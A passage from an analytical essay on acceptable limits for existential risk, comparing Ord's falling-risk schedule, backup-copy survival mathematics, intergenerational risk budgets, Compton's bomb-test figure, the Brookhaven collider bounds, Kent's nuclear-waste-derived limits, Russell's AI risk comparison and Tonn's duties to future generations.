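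The schedule is demanding, though, requiring the risk to fall to about 1 in 3.4 million by the 100th century. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview about *The Precipice*, Ord puts natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 a century. The schedule drops below that in the 45th century, so from then on humanity would have to protect itself against supervolcanoes and other natural dangers as well as its own technology.

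Ord thinks a continued decline may be easier than it sounds. Better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers would reduce risk in many centuries at once, so constant effort could keep lowering risk. Humanity may also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that technological development can itself lower risk. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord says that humanity has to stop creating new risks as well as reduce existing ones. He thinks new technologies carry a "shadow cost" in risk that their developers normally ignore, and he wants developers to treat safety as a cost of doing business.

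### When the risks have a finite sum

Ord's second case is an example of a general rule. Let r₁, r₂, r₃, … be the risks in successive periods, each given that humanity has survived until then, and all below 1. Humanity has a positive chance of surviving forever if and only if the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

The chance of surviving a period with risk r is 1 − r, which is never more than e^(−r). The chance of surviving every period is therefore at most e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)), which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the risks must eventually stay below one half. For any r below one half, 1 − r is at least e^(−2r), so the chance of surviving all the periods from then on is at least e^(−2S), where S is the sum of their risks. Since S is finite, this chance is above zero. Only a finite number of periods come earlier, and humanity has some chance of surviving each of them,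 so its chance of surviving every period is also above zero.

Even if risk falls towards zero, its sum over all future centuries can be infinite. Suppose the risk in century t is 1% divided by t, which gives 1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on. Each doubling of the number of centuries adds about 0.7 percentage points to the sum, so the sum grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. If the risk is instead 1% divided by t², the sum is only about 1.6%, and humanity has about a 98.4% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Eubanks shows that any power of t above 1 leaves some chance of surviving forever, although that chance shrinks towards zero as the power approaches 1.

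| Risk per century | Sum of the risks | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | infinite | about 10^−44 | 0 |
| 1% ÷ t | infinite | 91% | 0 |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% ÷ t² | 1.6% | 98% | 98% |
| 1 in 6, falling by a tenth each century | 167% | 17% | 17% |
| 1 in 6, falling by a hundredth each century | 1,667% | 1 in 37 million | 1 in 37 million |

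The last two rows start from Ord's estimate for the present century. Their sums are finite, so humanity has some chance of surviving for ever, but in the last row that chance is tiny. In the second row, catastrophe is certain eventually, but humanity's chance of survival doesn't fall to one half for about 10^30 centuries. Over a million years, this path is marginally safer than Ord's. Whether the sum is finite matters only if the future is endless, or nearly so. Otherwise, the important quantity is the size of the sum when the future ends.

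Michael Aird, who compiled the database of existential risk estimates, points out that yearly risk doesn't have to keep falling if it is low enough to begin with and the future is finite. Suppose the future has to end in a trillion years anyway, perhaps because the last stars die, and humanity keeps its risk at 1 in 100 trillion a year until then. Aird believes total risk would be around 1%, which is right, since 1 − (1 − 10^−14)^(10^12) is 0.995%.

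The end date matters a great deal, however. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that some stars in our galaxy will still be burning in 10 trillion years, and that new stars will form for millions of times as long. At Aird's constant rate, total risk would be 9.5% after 10 trillion years and nearly 100% by the end of the longer period.

It is also hard to see how anyone could establish that a yearly risk was as low as 1 in 100 trillion. This problem came up in a debate on the LessWrong forum about *Risk contracts*, which proposes tradeable permits for taking existential risks, modelled on carbon emissions permits. One critic doubted that people could measure such risks even at the level of 1 in a trillion. The proposer replied that an upper bound is enough, as when rocket engineers calculate how many duplicate components they need. Another critic pointed to Long-Term Capital Management,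 an investment fund that collapsed even though its own models showed little risk. The fund is the better guide, because a calculation that gives 1 in 100 trillion provides little assurance if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model behind it is wrong.

### Backup copies

One way to keep risk falling is to keep adding independent copies of whatever has to survive. In an example from Eubanks, someone stores data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year, adds another drive every year, and rebuilds any that fail. The data is lost only if every drive fails in the same year, so it has a 28.9% chance of lasting forever.

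Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, prove that far slower growth is enough. If each copy has a probability μ of being lost in a given period, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all N copies at once is μ^N. They let the number of copies grow as the logarithm of time, N = log_a(t), where a is the base of the logarithm. Then

μ^N = t^(−ln(1/μ) / ln a)

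The risk now falls as a power of time. Its sum is finite if that power is above 1, which requires the base a to be less than 1/μ. A smaller base makes the number of copies grow faster.

For example, a civilisation might consist of separate settlements that each have a 1 in 10 chance of dying out in any century, with the survivors always refounding the ones that fail. If it adds one settlement each time its age grows tenfold, its risk falls roughly as 1/t and it will eventually fail, but if it adds two, its risk falls roughly as 1/t² and it can last for ever. If it started with three settlements and added two each time, it would need only 11 after a million years and 17 after a billion, and its chance of never failing would be about 99.0%. If it started with one and added two at the same rate, its chance would be only 35%, because it would depend on a single settlement for its first nine centuries.

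Sandberg and Armstrong also consider copies that become safer with time. If the risk to each copy falls as 1/t, one backup is enough, because the chance of losing both at the same time falls as 1/t².

All of this assumes that the copies fail independently. Some correlation does little harm. If half of the copies always share the same fate, about twice as many are enough. But a constant risk to every copy at once, however small, makes it impossible to survive forever. If the 17 settlements shared a danger with a probability of 1 in a million per century, their chance of lasting a billion years would be at most 1 in 22,000. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared dangers to dominate in practice. They also note that the speed of light limits how fast the copies can spread, and that the expansion of the universe will eventually cap their number.

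The most worrying shared dangers for humanity are probably those that people could carry from one settlement to another. Distance protects well against an asteroid, but less well against a hostile AI system or a totalitarian government that spreads to every settlement. Such a government would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so backup settlements protect better against extinction than against existential catastrophe in general.

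### How large should the budget be?

The 10% figure comes from the two numbers in Ord's example, and he doesn't argue for it as a limit. If the first century's risk were 2% instead of 1%, total risk would be about 18%. His stated aim is to reduce total risk by as many percentage points as possible, which doesn't set a limit.

Any of these limits would be very strict for a civilisation hoping to last a billion years. Even a 50% limit on total risk would allow a constant risk of only about 1 in 1.4 billion a year, which is less than a thousandth of the lowest upper bound on the natural extinction rate.

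The choice of total risk budget matters more in the near future. On Ord's estimate, natural risk alone would use up a 1% budget in about 10,000 years and a 10% budget in about 100,000. A 50% budget would be easier to meet, but choosing it would come close to accepting the 50% chance of survival that Ord already gives humanity.

*Risk contracts* suggested giving each person alive in 2016 a risk budget of 10^−15. For about 7.5 billion people, that totals about 1 in 130,000, less than one ten-thousandth of Ord's 10%. A critic asked where the number came from and suggested that any sensible budget would have to come from weighing costs against benefits. The author later conceded that the choice was arbitrary.

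The critic seems right about this. If humanity could cut total risk from 10% to 1% with little sacrifice, stopping at 10% would be reckless. If no achievable policy could get total risk below 30%, a 10% limit would not help anyone choose among the achievable policies. Picking a reasonable limit therefore requires some idea of what humanity would have to give up to meet it.

A fixed limit may still be useful when many people make risky decisions separately. The author asks what would happen if everyone thought it reasonable to take a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying the world for a huge personal gain. If a thousand people independently took that gamble, the world would have only a 37% chance of surviving. A shared limit could prevent this even if its exact size were somewhat arbitrary, just as a fishing quota can save a fishery without being the perfect number.

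### Dividing it between generations

**Equal shares** of any finite risk budget would be zero in an endless future, even though dividing the budget equally looks fair. If the future lasts only a billion years, a 10% budget still gives each century just 1 in 95 million, approximately. On Ord's estimate, the risk this century is roughly 16 million times that share. People alive today could not reduce risk to that level in time, because they inherited nuclear weapons and much of the knowledge needed to engineer diseases. *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) derives its own very strict limits from several duties, including fairness between generations.

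**Shares by population** would give every person the same allowance whenever they live. A century with 10 billion people could then take ten times as much risk as one with a billion. But a catastrophe in the larger century would also kill ten times as many people, so that century's expected deaths would be a hundred times higher. Someone who wanted to minimise expected deaths would instead give crowded centuries less risk. *Risk contracts* has a different problem. It gives the whole budget to people already alive, so later generations would have only what their ancestors chose to leave them.

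**Shares by cost** would let each generation take more risk the more expensive safety is at the time. This wastes the least effort, and it would probably favour the present, since later generations are likely to be richer and to know more. But it also rewards neglect, because a generation that never invested in safety would find every reduction expensive and could claim a larger share.

The work needed to follow a risk schedule depends on its shape as well as its total risk. *Risk contracts* describes a chain of AI systems in which each builds the next and passes on a fixed fraction of its own risk budget. If each additional unit of work halves the risk, the work required of each system grows steadily along the chain, and the total work grows with the square of the chain's length. On the same assumption, Ord's schedule would require about 1,500 more units of work in the 10,000th century than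 in the first. The 1/t² schedule would require only about 27 more, and its total risk is also far lower. But it requires more work in the second century, when people would have to cut the first century's risk by three quarters, compared with a tenth under Ord's schedule. If Ord is right that good institutions keep reducing risk long after people build them, a steep early cut would also be worth the effort. At a seminar that NTI reported on, Ord suggested that the world could begin by spending 1% of its GDP on protection.

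Economists have studied a similar problem for carbon emissions, in which a budget limits total emissions and climate change brings a small risk of extinction. Earlier work had found that a planner who cares little about inequality between generations should choose a tight carbon budget. Mejean's *When opposites attract* finds that a tight budget is also best for a planner who cares about it a great deal, because weak climate policy could leave a small and relatively poor population in the future. A stronger preference for large populations also makes the best budget tighter, except when aversion to inequality is extreme. The result is about emissions and doesn't determine how to share out existential risk, but it does show that people with quite different ideas of fairness can agree that the present generation should leave more for later ones.

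None of these rules accounts for when a risk occurs. A 1% risk this century uses as much of the budget as a 1% risk a million years from now, although the earlier risk endangers a million more years of history.

### Is a risk still spent after humanity survives it?

A critic of *Risk contracts* objected that a risk budget "replenishes". Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday takes a small risk of dying, but by Saturday they know they survived, and their whole future is still ahead of them. The critic also gave the example of Russian roulette with a six-chambered gun. If each pull of the trigger uses 1/6 of a budget of 1, nothing is left after six pulls. Yet someone who pulled the trigger seven times, spinning the chambers each time, would have a 28% chance of surviving. The seven pulls add up to 7/6 of the budget when counted separately, but only 72% of it when counted as one event.

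The author correctly replied that the difference between adding and multiplying is negligible for small probabilities. He also argued that taking a risk counts against the budget even if nothing goes wrong, because it destroys a fraction of the futures that were possible at the time.

Resetting the budget after each century humanity survives would defeat its purpose. Suppose the people of each century allow themselves a 10% total risk over the whole future. They take a 1% risk in their own century and sincerely plan for their descendants to cut it by a tenth every century. If their descendants survive, they reset the budget and do the same, so the cuts never happen. Every generation's plan has a total risk under 10%, but the risk stays at 1% per century and humanity lasts 100 centuries on average.

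Refusing to reset the budget is awkward too. Ord's estimate of the risk this century is 16.7%, which would exceed a 10% budget before 2120. People alive then would have survived the danger but would have no budget left, and they couldn't reduce their own risk to zero or undo the risk their ancestors had taken. If Ord's estimate is three times too high, this century still uses more than half the budget. Aird also records the philosopher William MacAskill's estimate of 1% for the 21st century, which would use only a tenth.

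A better rule would fix the schedule of risk limits instead of the balance. In Ord's example, people in the second century may take a risk of 0.9% and people in the third 0.81%, and surviving doesn't raise these limits. After the first century, the remaining total risk is 8.6%, as the original plan intended. If one century exceeds its limit, the next still has a limit it can try to meet. The first step would be to reduce this century's risk to 1%, which Ord told the Future of Life Institute humanity could manage "if we really played our cards right". In his 80,000 Hours interview, he said that risk at today's level could continue for only a handful of centuries. At 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have a 40% chance of surviving five centuries.

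### Whether lower risk is always better

A civilisation could stay within its risk budget by making the future worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world where small terrorist groups can make biological weapons that could kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

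If the future without the government is worth 100 when humanity survives, its expected value is 99. With the government, survival is certain but the future is worth only 95. Preventing extinction adds 1 to the expected value, but making the surviving future worse subtracts 5. With these values, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk greater than 5%. Yet the government is the right choice under "Maxipok", Bostrom's principle that people acting for the good of all should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

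A limit on total risk is less vulnerable to this example than Maxipok is. A civilisation with plenty of its 10% budget left could accept the 1% risk and keep its freedom. But one that had nearly used up its budget might have to choose the government to stay within the limit, even though the future would be worse on average. On Ord's estimate, humanity is closer to the second case.

Defenders of existential security can reply that a government bad enough to destroy most of humanity's potential would itself be an existential catastrophe, so total risk already includes the chance of one. This reply doesn't help with the example, because a 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

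A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a version of the same argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects Maxipok as a strict principle but thinks it may still be valuable as a rule of thumb. The same defence works for a risk budget. Most ways of preventing engineered pandemics or nuclear war don't involve a permanent loss of freedom, and for those a lower total risk is a good guide to a better future. When a safety measure would permanently change how people live, someone has to compare the two losses directly, as in the example of the world government.

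## Fixed limits drawn from safety rules and duties to later generations

Other writers have tried to base a limit on something people already accept, such as a safety rule for nuclear waste or a duty to later generations, whereas Ord doesn't derive his own 10% from anything. These writers' limits range from about 3 in a million to less than 1 in 10^20.

### Compton's three in a million

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb, considered whether an explosion could start an unstoppable chain reaction in the air or the oceans. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview published in *American Weekly* in 1959. According to Kent, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and the calculated figure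 was slightly lower.

It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated such a number. The Los Alamos analysis used well-established physics to argue that the reaction could not sustain itself, and contained no estimate of the risk. It left open only a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a key figure at Los Alamos, about this. Bethe replied through an intermediary that the analysis was definitive, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large".

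Bethe was talking about the size of the risk, not how much risk Compton would have accepted. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's account, although he would have had every reason to if she had misunderstood him. Kent infers that Compton did think three in a million was about the most risk the war effort could justify. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Leaders who were already sending far more soldiers to their deaths might have accepted that many, but many of the people at risk lived in neutral countries and had no say.

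Compton's limit is a weak precedent, because he gave no reason for choosing three in a million over thirty in a million or three in a billion. It does show that a responsible scientist could accept such a limit. Readers in 1959 don't seem to have objected, since Kent found no sign of controversy.

### The collider dispute

Half a century later, the physicists who defended the Brookhaven collider also called a risk acceptable without first saying how low it had to be. Their evidence came from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years. If such collisions could produce killer strangelets, they should have destroyed the Moon or many stars by now. The survival of these bodies puts an upper bound on the danger.

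Two groups worked out bounds on the risk from the collider's planned ten-year run. Dar and colleagues' main bound, based on supernovae, was 2 in 100 million. For a process that would take up to a billion years to destroy the Earth, their bound was 2 in a million. Busza and colleagues based their bounds on the survival of the Moon. Their revised bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic they were about the behaviour of strangelets.

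Dar and colleagues' main result was that a ten-year run of the collider had at most a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth. They called this "a safe and stringent upper bound" and said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. As Kent points out, this doesn't follow. Five hundred million years is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried that much risk, the total risk would be 63%. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues described the same bound as 100 million times lower than safety required. But a risk 100 million times higher would probably destroy the Earth within about five years. They also said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they removed these remarks and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

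In a note added to his paper in 2015, Kent guesses at how the mistake arose. On the most pessimistic assumptions in that first version, if the collider were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been e^(−10,000), effectively zero. This rules out only near-certain disaster, although it sounds extremely reassuring. If the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is little evidence against a risk of that size.

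The dispute also turned on whether 2 in 100 million is a small number when everyone's life is at stake. For 6 billion people, it comes to the 120 expected deaths that the head of CERN's safety panel thought it absurd to calculate. The most pessimistic of the revised Moon bounds comes to 60,000. (Earlier versions of Kent's paper had accidentally doubled the probability behind this figure.)

Kent's defence of the calculation assumes risk aversion, the principle that a gamble is at least as bad as its average outcome. It also assumes that the harm from deaths rises at least in proportion to their number. Killing 6 billion people is then at least 50 million times as bad as killing 120, so a 1 in 50 million chance of killing 6 billion is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

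Someone could reject risk aversion here because the gamble would almost certainly kill nobody, and each person's chance of dying is the same as if the experiment were certain to kill 120 people chosen at random. But they would have to explain why a risk to all of humanity calls for less caution than an ordinary financial risk, where people routinely pay extra to avoid large losses.

Kent then asks how many certain deaths the public would have accepted for the experiment. He guesses that most answers would be below about 10, and he is confident that no government would have authorised a collider certain to kill 120 people. To keep expected deaths below one, the experiment's total risk must be below about 1 in 6 billion. Of the two groups' bounds, only the most optimistic one derived from the Moon is low enough, at 0.12 expected deaths.

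None of this shows that the collider was dangerous, and Kent doesn't dispute the theoretical case against strangelets. His test applies when someone offers a bound on the risk as sufficient reassurance by itself. If we wouldn't go ahead knowing that the true risk was as high as the bound allows, the case for safety has to rest on something else as well.

### Scaling up a rule for nuclear waste

To get a limit that doesn't depend on guesses about public opinion, Kent uses the UK National Radiological Protection Board's rules for burying solid nuclear waste. The risk of serious harm to health from a disposal site had to be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and operators had to keep looking for improvements until it fell below 1 in a million. A separate limit of 1 in a million a year covered unlikely natural events that could release enough radiation to cause serious harm. These figures applied to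 the people most at risk because of where or how they lived, typically a group of a few to a few hundred. Kent says such a release would typically kill fewer than 10 people, and he uses 5 as a round figure.

The rest is a short calculation. A 1 in a million yearly chance of killing 5 people gives 5 × 10^−6 expected deaths a year. A catastrophe that kills all 6 billion people must have a much lower probability to give the same number:

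5 × 10^−6 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^−15 a year

Because he also assumes risk aversion, Kent concludes that an acceptable risk must be well below 10^−15 a year, or 1 in a million billion.

This counts only people alive now. Kent sees no good reason to value an unknown contemporary's life above an unknown successor's, and the radiation rules also said that future people should have at least as much protection as present ones. He then makes a deliberately crude estimate of how many future people there could be. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity lasts for the billion years that the Earth has left, the total is 10^17 lives. That is 10 million times the present population, so the limit has to be 10 million times lower:

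10^−15 ÷ 10^7 = 10^−22 a year

The result depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise last. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* also assumes a population of 10 billion, but only for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* survived. On that assumption, Kent's method gives a limit of about 6 × 10^−20, 600 times looser. If humanity could expect only another 1,000 years, like the civilisation facing a 0.1% risk each year, counting future lives would make his limit of 10^−15 about 10 times tighter.

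Another question is whether unborn people should count at all. Kent asks readers to compare a disaster that kills everyone with one that kills almost everyone but leaves the planet habitable. The immediate death tolls are nearly equal, so people who think the first is far worse must place a high value on future lives. People who don't value future lives highly have no reason to accept 10^−22. Kent concedes that it's hard to say who would bear the loss of people who never exist.

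Kent's limit of 10^−15 depends on a reading of the radiation rules that regulators may not have intended. A limit of 1 in a million for the people most at risk can be a promise to each of them. If that promise covered the whole world, nobody's yearly chance of dying in a global catastrophe should exceed 10^−6. Kent instead treats the rule as a limit on expected deaths, which makes his limit about a billion times stricter. The number of deaths per accident matters much less. If the typical accident killed 300 people instead of 5, the limit would be about 5 × 10^−14.

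Kent's calculation also starts from the nuclear waste industry, which is unusually cautious. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide, and hardly anyone wants to ban it. Scaling up that death toll in the same way for today's 8 billion people gives an acceptable extinction risk of about 1 in 8,000 a year, more than 100 billion times Kent's limit. Existing policy is too inconsistent to give a single answer, so anyone defending Kent's limit has to explain why nuclear waste is a better comparison than road traffic.

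*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments on pathogens, discusses one explanation from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Roads plausibly pass this test, since most people at risk from them also use them or depend on goods carried on them. A physics experiment offers much less to most of the people it might kill. Waste from a nuclear power station is probably somewhere in between, and people living thousands of years after the station closes will benefit very little from its electricity.

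### Benefits and the fear of halting progress

One objection to Kent's limits is that they ignore what people gain by taking a risk, and he accepts that this is partly fair. Research might lead to a discovery that saves a great many future lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 10^−15. The research might also lead to unforeseen harm, but someone who thinks science has done more good than harm has a reason to allow a somewhat higher risk.

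But he doesn't think the objection shows that the collider bound is good enough. He had already taken the value of the experiment into account when he judged that the public would not accept 120 certain deaths. And if the benefits do justify a risk, its defenders should say so openly instead of making the different claim that the risk is negligible.

Another worry is that limits this strict would stop far more than collider experiments, and perhaps make normal life impossible. Hansson has a similar concern about any absolute ban on imposing risk, because even driving down a street endangers people who haven't consented. Kent replies that limits of 1 in a million are already common, and that he sees no obvious reason why careful work couldn't make the risk of a global catastrophe from one cause many times lower. Brookhaven could have commissioned more theoretical work and run small trial experiments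 first, which would almost certainly have tightened the bounds. Kent accepts that some interesting experiments might be delayed or never happen. He would reconsider a limit that proved impossible to apply consistently, but he wants to see specific examples first.

This reply is convincing for colliders, where the danger would come from a single physical mechanism and the Moon has survived similar collisions in nature. It is less convincing for pathogen research, where the danger depends on human error and malice. Better filters can make a laboratory safer, but there is no natural evidence comparable to the Moon's survival that its work is safe.

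People take risks for pleasure, and few arrange their lives to survive as long as possible. Kent finds it arguable that humanity should be equally relaxed about its own survival, but he thinks public policy counts lives because people share that value more widely and hold it more strongly than most others. Also, unlike a mountaineer, most of the people a global catastrophe would kill have no part in choosing the danger.

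Kent doesn't expect everyone to agree on a single number. Above all, he wants people to set acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it. That would have prevented the worst feature of the Brookhaven debate, which was that the people who wanted to run the collider also decided how safe it had to be.

### Russell's comparison with nuclear meltdowns

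The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, also starts from nuclear safety but reaches a much looser limit. In an interview by Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he says that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction "has got to be" between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Shortform's summary of a podcast interview with him, *The Man Who Wrote the Book on AI* (2025), gives the looser figure of 1 in 100 million.

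Russell's limit is only 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for meltdowns. If expected deaths were the right measure, this would make sense only if a meltdown killed between 1% and 10% of humanity, or 80 million to 800 million people. By the same measure, a meltdown that killed 10,000 people would imply a limit for extinction of about 10^−13 a year. Russell's "has got to be" reads more like a claim that extinction is obviously much worse than a meltdown, so the limit must be at least somewhat stricter. This claim is hard to dispute, and people can accept it without taking a view on future lives or risk aversion, but it shows only that his limit isn't too strict.

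He also says that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Multiplying either end of his range by the matching figure gives a present risk of about 0.1% a year. Whitworth's article quotes much larger numbers from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10%.

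Neither number was given with a time period. If Pichai's 10% is spread evenly over a century, it is about 0.1% a year, the same as Russell's implied figure. If it is spread over ten years, it is about 1% a year, which is a million to 10 million times Russell's limit. The company heads were also talking about catastrophic harm, which may not mean extinction.

Russell compares building AI systems more powerful than people to putting the whole world on an aeroplane that takes off and never lands. The comparison suggests that his own limit may be too loose, because a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million would be extremely good for an ordinary flight but not for one that has to last a billion years. At an NDTV summit in New Delhi, he recommended a separate limit for each kind of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. This would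 at least allow a stricter limit for extinction than for a disaster humanity could recover from.

### Tonn's three duties

Tonn, who works in futures studies, derives limits from duties to later generations instead of from existing safety rules. He uses three criteria, which he calls fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options, and finds that all the limits are at or below 10^−20. The abstract of his paper gives no time period for that number. If it is a yearly risk, it is 100,000 times stricter than Kent's limit for people alive now. *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, a related article from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, suggests planning over 1,000 years. If 10^−20 is the total risk over that period, the yearly limit is 10^−23.

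None of these duties includes a numerical limit. To derive one, someone has to decide how much is at stake and what chance of failure is tolerable. Some illustrative figures, which are not Tonn's, show what assumptions are needed to reach a limit of 10^−20.

Fairness could mean that people today should not expose later generations to more danger than they would accept themselves. This principle alone sets a relatively loose limit, because if a risk of 1 in a million a year is acceptable now, keeping the same rate protects people equally whenever they live. Reaching 10^−20 requires adding up the people who would die or never be born. With Kent's 10^17 future lives, a risk of 10^−20 amounts to a thousandth of one expected death, so a fairness rule this strict would have to prohibit even a hundredth of an expected death.

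**Unfinished business** is the idea that extinction would be bad because humanity still has important things to do. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, applies this idea to culture. Humans build on what earlier generations learned, and they have only recently begun to do so quickly. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one kind of stone tool to the next, but gene editing came only about 250 years after the discovery of cells. He thinks it would be a loss if this development stopped now.

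Knutzen argues that some important tasks don't count as reasons for humanity to continue. Ending hunger is urgent while there are people, but nobody would keep the species going just to end hunger. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to keep it going. His argument doesn't rely on the value of adding happy people to the world, so people who reject Kent's factor of 10 million can still accept it.

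This idea does not easily justify a limit of 10^−20 a year, though. If humanity's business takes a billion years, a yearly risk of 1 in a trillion, or 10^−12, is low enough to give a 99.9% chance of finishing it. At 10^−20 a year, the chance of failing to finish would be 1 in 100 billion, or 1 in 100 million if the work took a trillion years. Such a strict limit has to come from a demand for near certainty, and the duty doesn't explain why 99.9% would not be enough. The duty would also stop applying if humanity ever finished its business, although on Knutzen's account there may always be more to do.

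*Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* (Tonn and Tonn, 2025) describes **maintaining options** as a duty to leave later generations free to choose their own paths. Extinction removes every option. If a 1 in a million chance of doing this to the people of one century is tolerable, and there could be 10 million more centuries, dividing the chance by the number of centuries gives a limit of 10^−13. Counting each of Kent's 10^17 future people separately gives 10^−23. Tonn's limit is between the two, so it matters a great deal whether options belong to generations or to individuals.

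This duty can also count against a very strict limit. If the only way to reach 10^−20 were to ban whole fields of research forever, later generations would survive but with fewer options.

All three calculations assume that duties extend to the distant future. Tonn and Tonn suggest that doctors and futurists talk about extinction in terms of people's descendants, and they cite the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society must concern itself with at least the next two generations. If our duties went no further, and each generation were the same size, they would cover three times as many people as are alive now, and Kent's first limit would become three times stricter instead of 10 million times stricter.

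### What to do above the limit

*Preventing the Next Mass Extinction* argues that humanity is nowhere near meeting such standards for mass deaths or the loss of other species. It claims that humanity meets the standard for its own extinction, but only "by chance, not by design". This is hard to believe if that standard is anything like 10^−20 a year, because Ord's estimate of natural risk alone is about 1 in a million a year, or 100 trillion times higher.

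Most people would conclude that humanity is far above any limit of this kind, and the question is then how much to do about it. Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, set out six levels of action. Level I is to do nothing. Level VI is an extreme war footing, in which societies organise their economies around reducing the risk of extinction. The choice of level depends on the pattern of risk over the next 1,000 years and on which of three perspectives people adopt, namely fairness, maintaining options or "no regrets". (In policy debates, a no-regrets measure is usually one that would be worth taking even if the danger turned out to be small.)

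Their framework describes the risk with a lower and an upper probability instead of a single estimate. This is sensible, especially since Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, say that no existing estimate of extinction risk rests on a rigorous method. A range also shows when a limit is useful. Suppose a future civilisation thinks its yearly risk is between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in a million. Russell's limit is inside that range, so better evidence could show whether the civilisation meets it. Tonn's limit is far below the range, so no plausible discovery would show that the civilisation meets it.

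People can't use a limit to decide when to move from one level of action to another if every realistic civilisation exceeds it. If exceeding 10^−20 were enough to justify Level VI, humanity would stay on a war footing even after it had removed every danger of its own making, because natural risks alone would exceed the limit. Tonn and Tonn acknowledge that people already worry about giving up income and quality of life for unknown people in a distant future. It would be better to choose a level of action by how much risk it would remove and what people would have to give up for it.

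### The limits compared

Some of these limits apply to a single event, so to convert them to yearly rates we must assume how often people will take a similar risk. Compton's limit of three in a million is 3 × 10^−6 a year if people take such a risk every year, but 3 × 10^−8 a year if they take it once a century. The collider bound covers ten years of operation, so its yearly equivalent is a tenth of the stated figure.

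The table's last column shows the total risk over a billion years if humanity's whole yearly risk equaled the limit. The table also includes the asteroid test and a 10% risk budget for comparison.

| Limit | As stated | Yearly rate | Total risk over a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, for a bomb test | 3 in a million, once | 3 × 10^−6 if repeated yearly, 3 × 10^−8 if once a century | almost 100% |
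| UK waste rule, as a promise to each person | 1 in a million a year | 10^−6 | almost 100% |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year | 10^−8 to 10^−9 | 99.995% to 63% |
| Collider bound that physicists called safe | 2 in 100 million in ten years | 2 × 10^−9 | 86% |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion a year | 10^−9 | 63% |
| 10% risk budget | 10% in a billion years | 10^−10 | 10% |
| Kent, under one expected death from the collider | 1 in 6 billion in ten years | 1.7 × 10^−11 | 1.7% |
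| Kent, people alive now | 10^−15 a year | 10^−15 | 1 in a million |
| Tonn | 10^−20 or below | 10^−20 if yearly, 10^−23 if over 1,000 years | 1 in 100 billion, or 1 in 100 trillion |
| Kent, with future lives | 10^−22 a year | 10^−22 | 1 in 10 trillion |

The UK waste rule appears in three forms, whose limits span 16 orders of magnitude. As a promise to each person, it limits risk to 10^−6. Adding up the deaths of everyone alive lowers that limit by about nine orders of magnitude, and adding future lives lowers it by another seven. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a collider or a pathogen and still disagree by a factor of 10^16 about how safe it has to be.

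Kent's limit also applies to the risk from one avoidable activity, while a risk budget covers everything that could end humanity. This makes the two easier to reconcile than they appear in the table. A civilisation could run 100,000 activities at once, each at Kent's limit of 10^−15 a year, and their combined risk would be 10^−10 a year, just within a 10% budget for a billion years. As a limit on humanity's total risk, however, 10^−15 a year would be about a billion times lower than Ord's estimate of the natural risk.

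The civilisation at 0.1% a year exceeds every limit in the table. Its risk is over 300 times the loosest limit, which already assumes someone takes Compton's wartime gamble every year.

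## Risk per year and risk per transition

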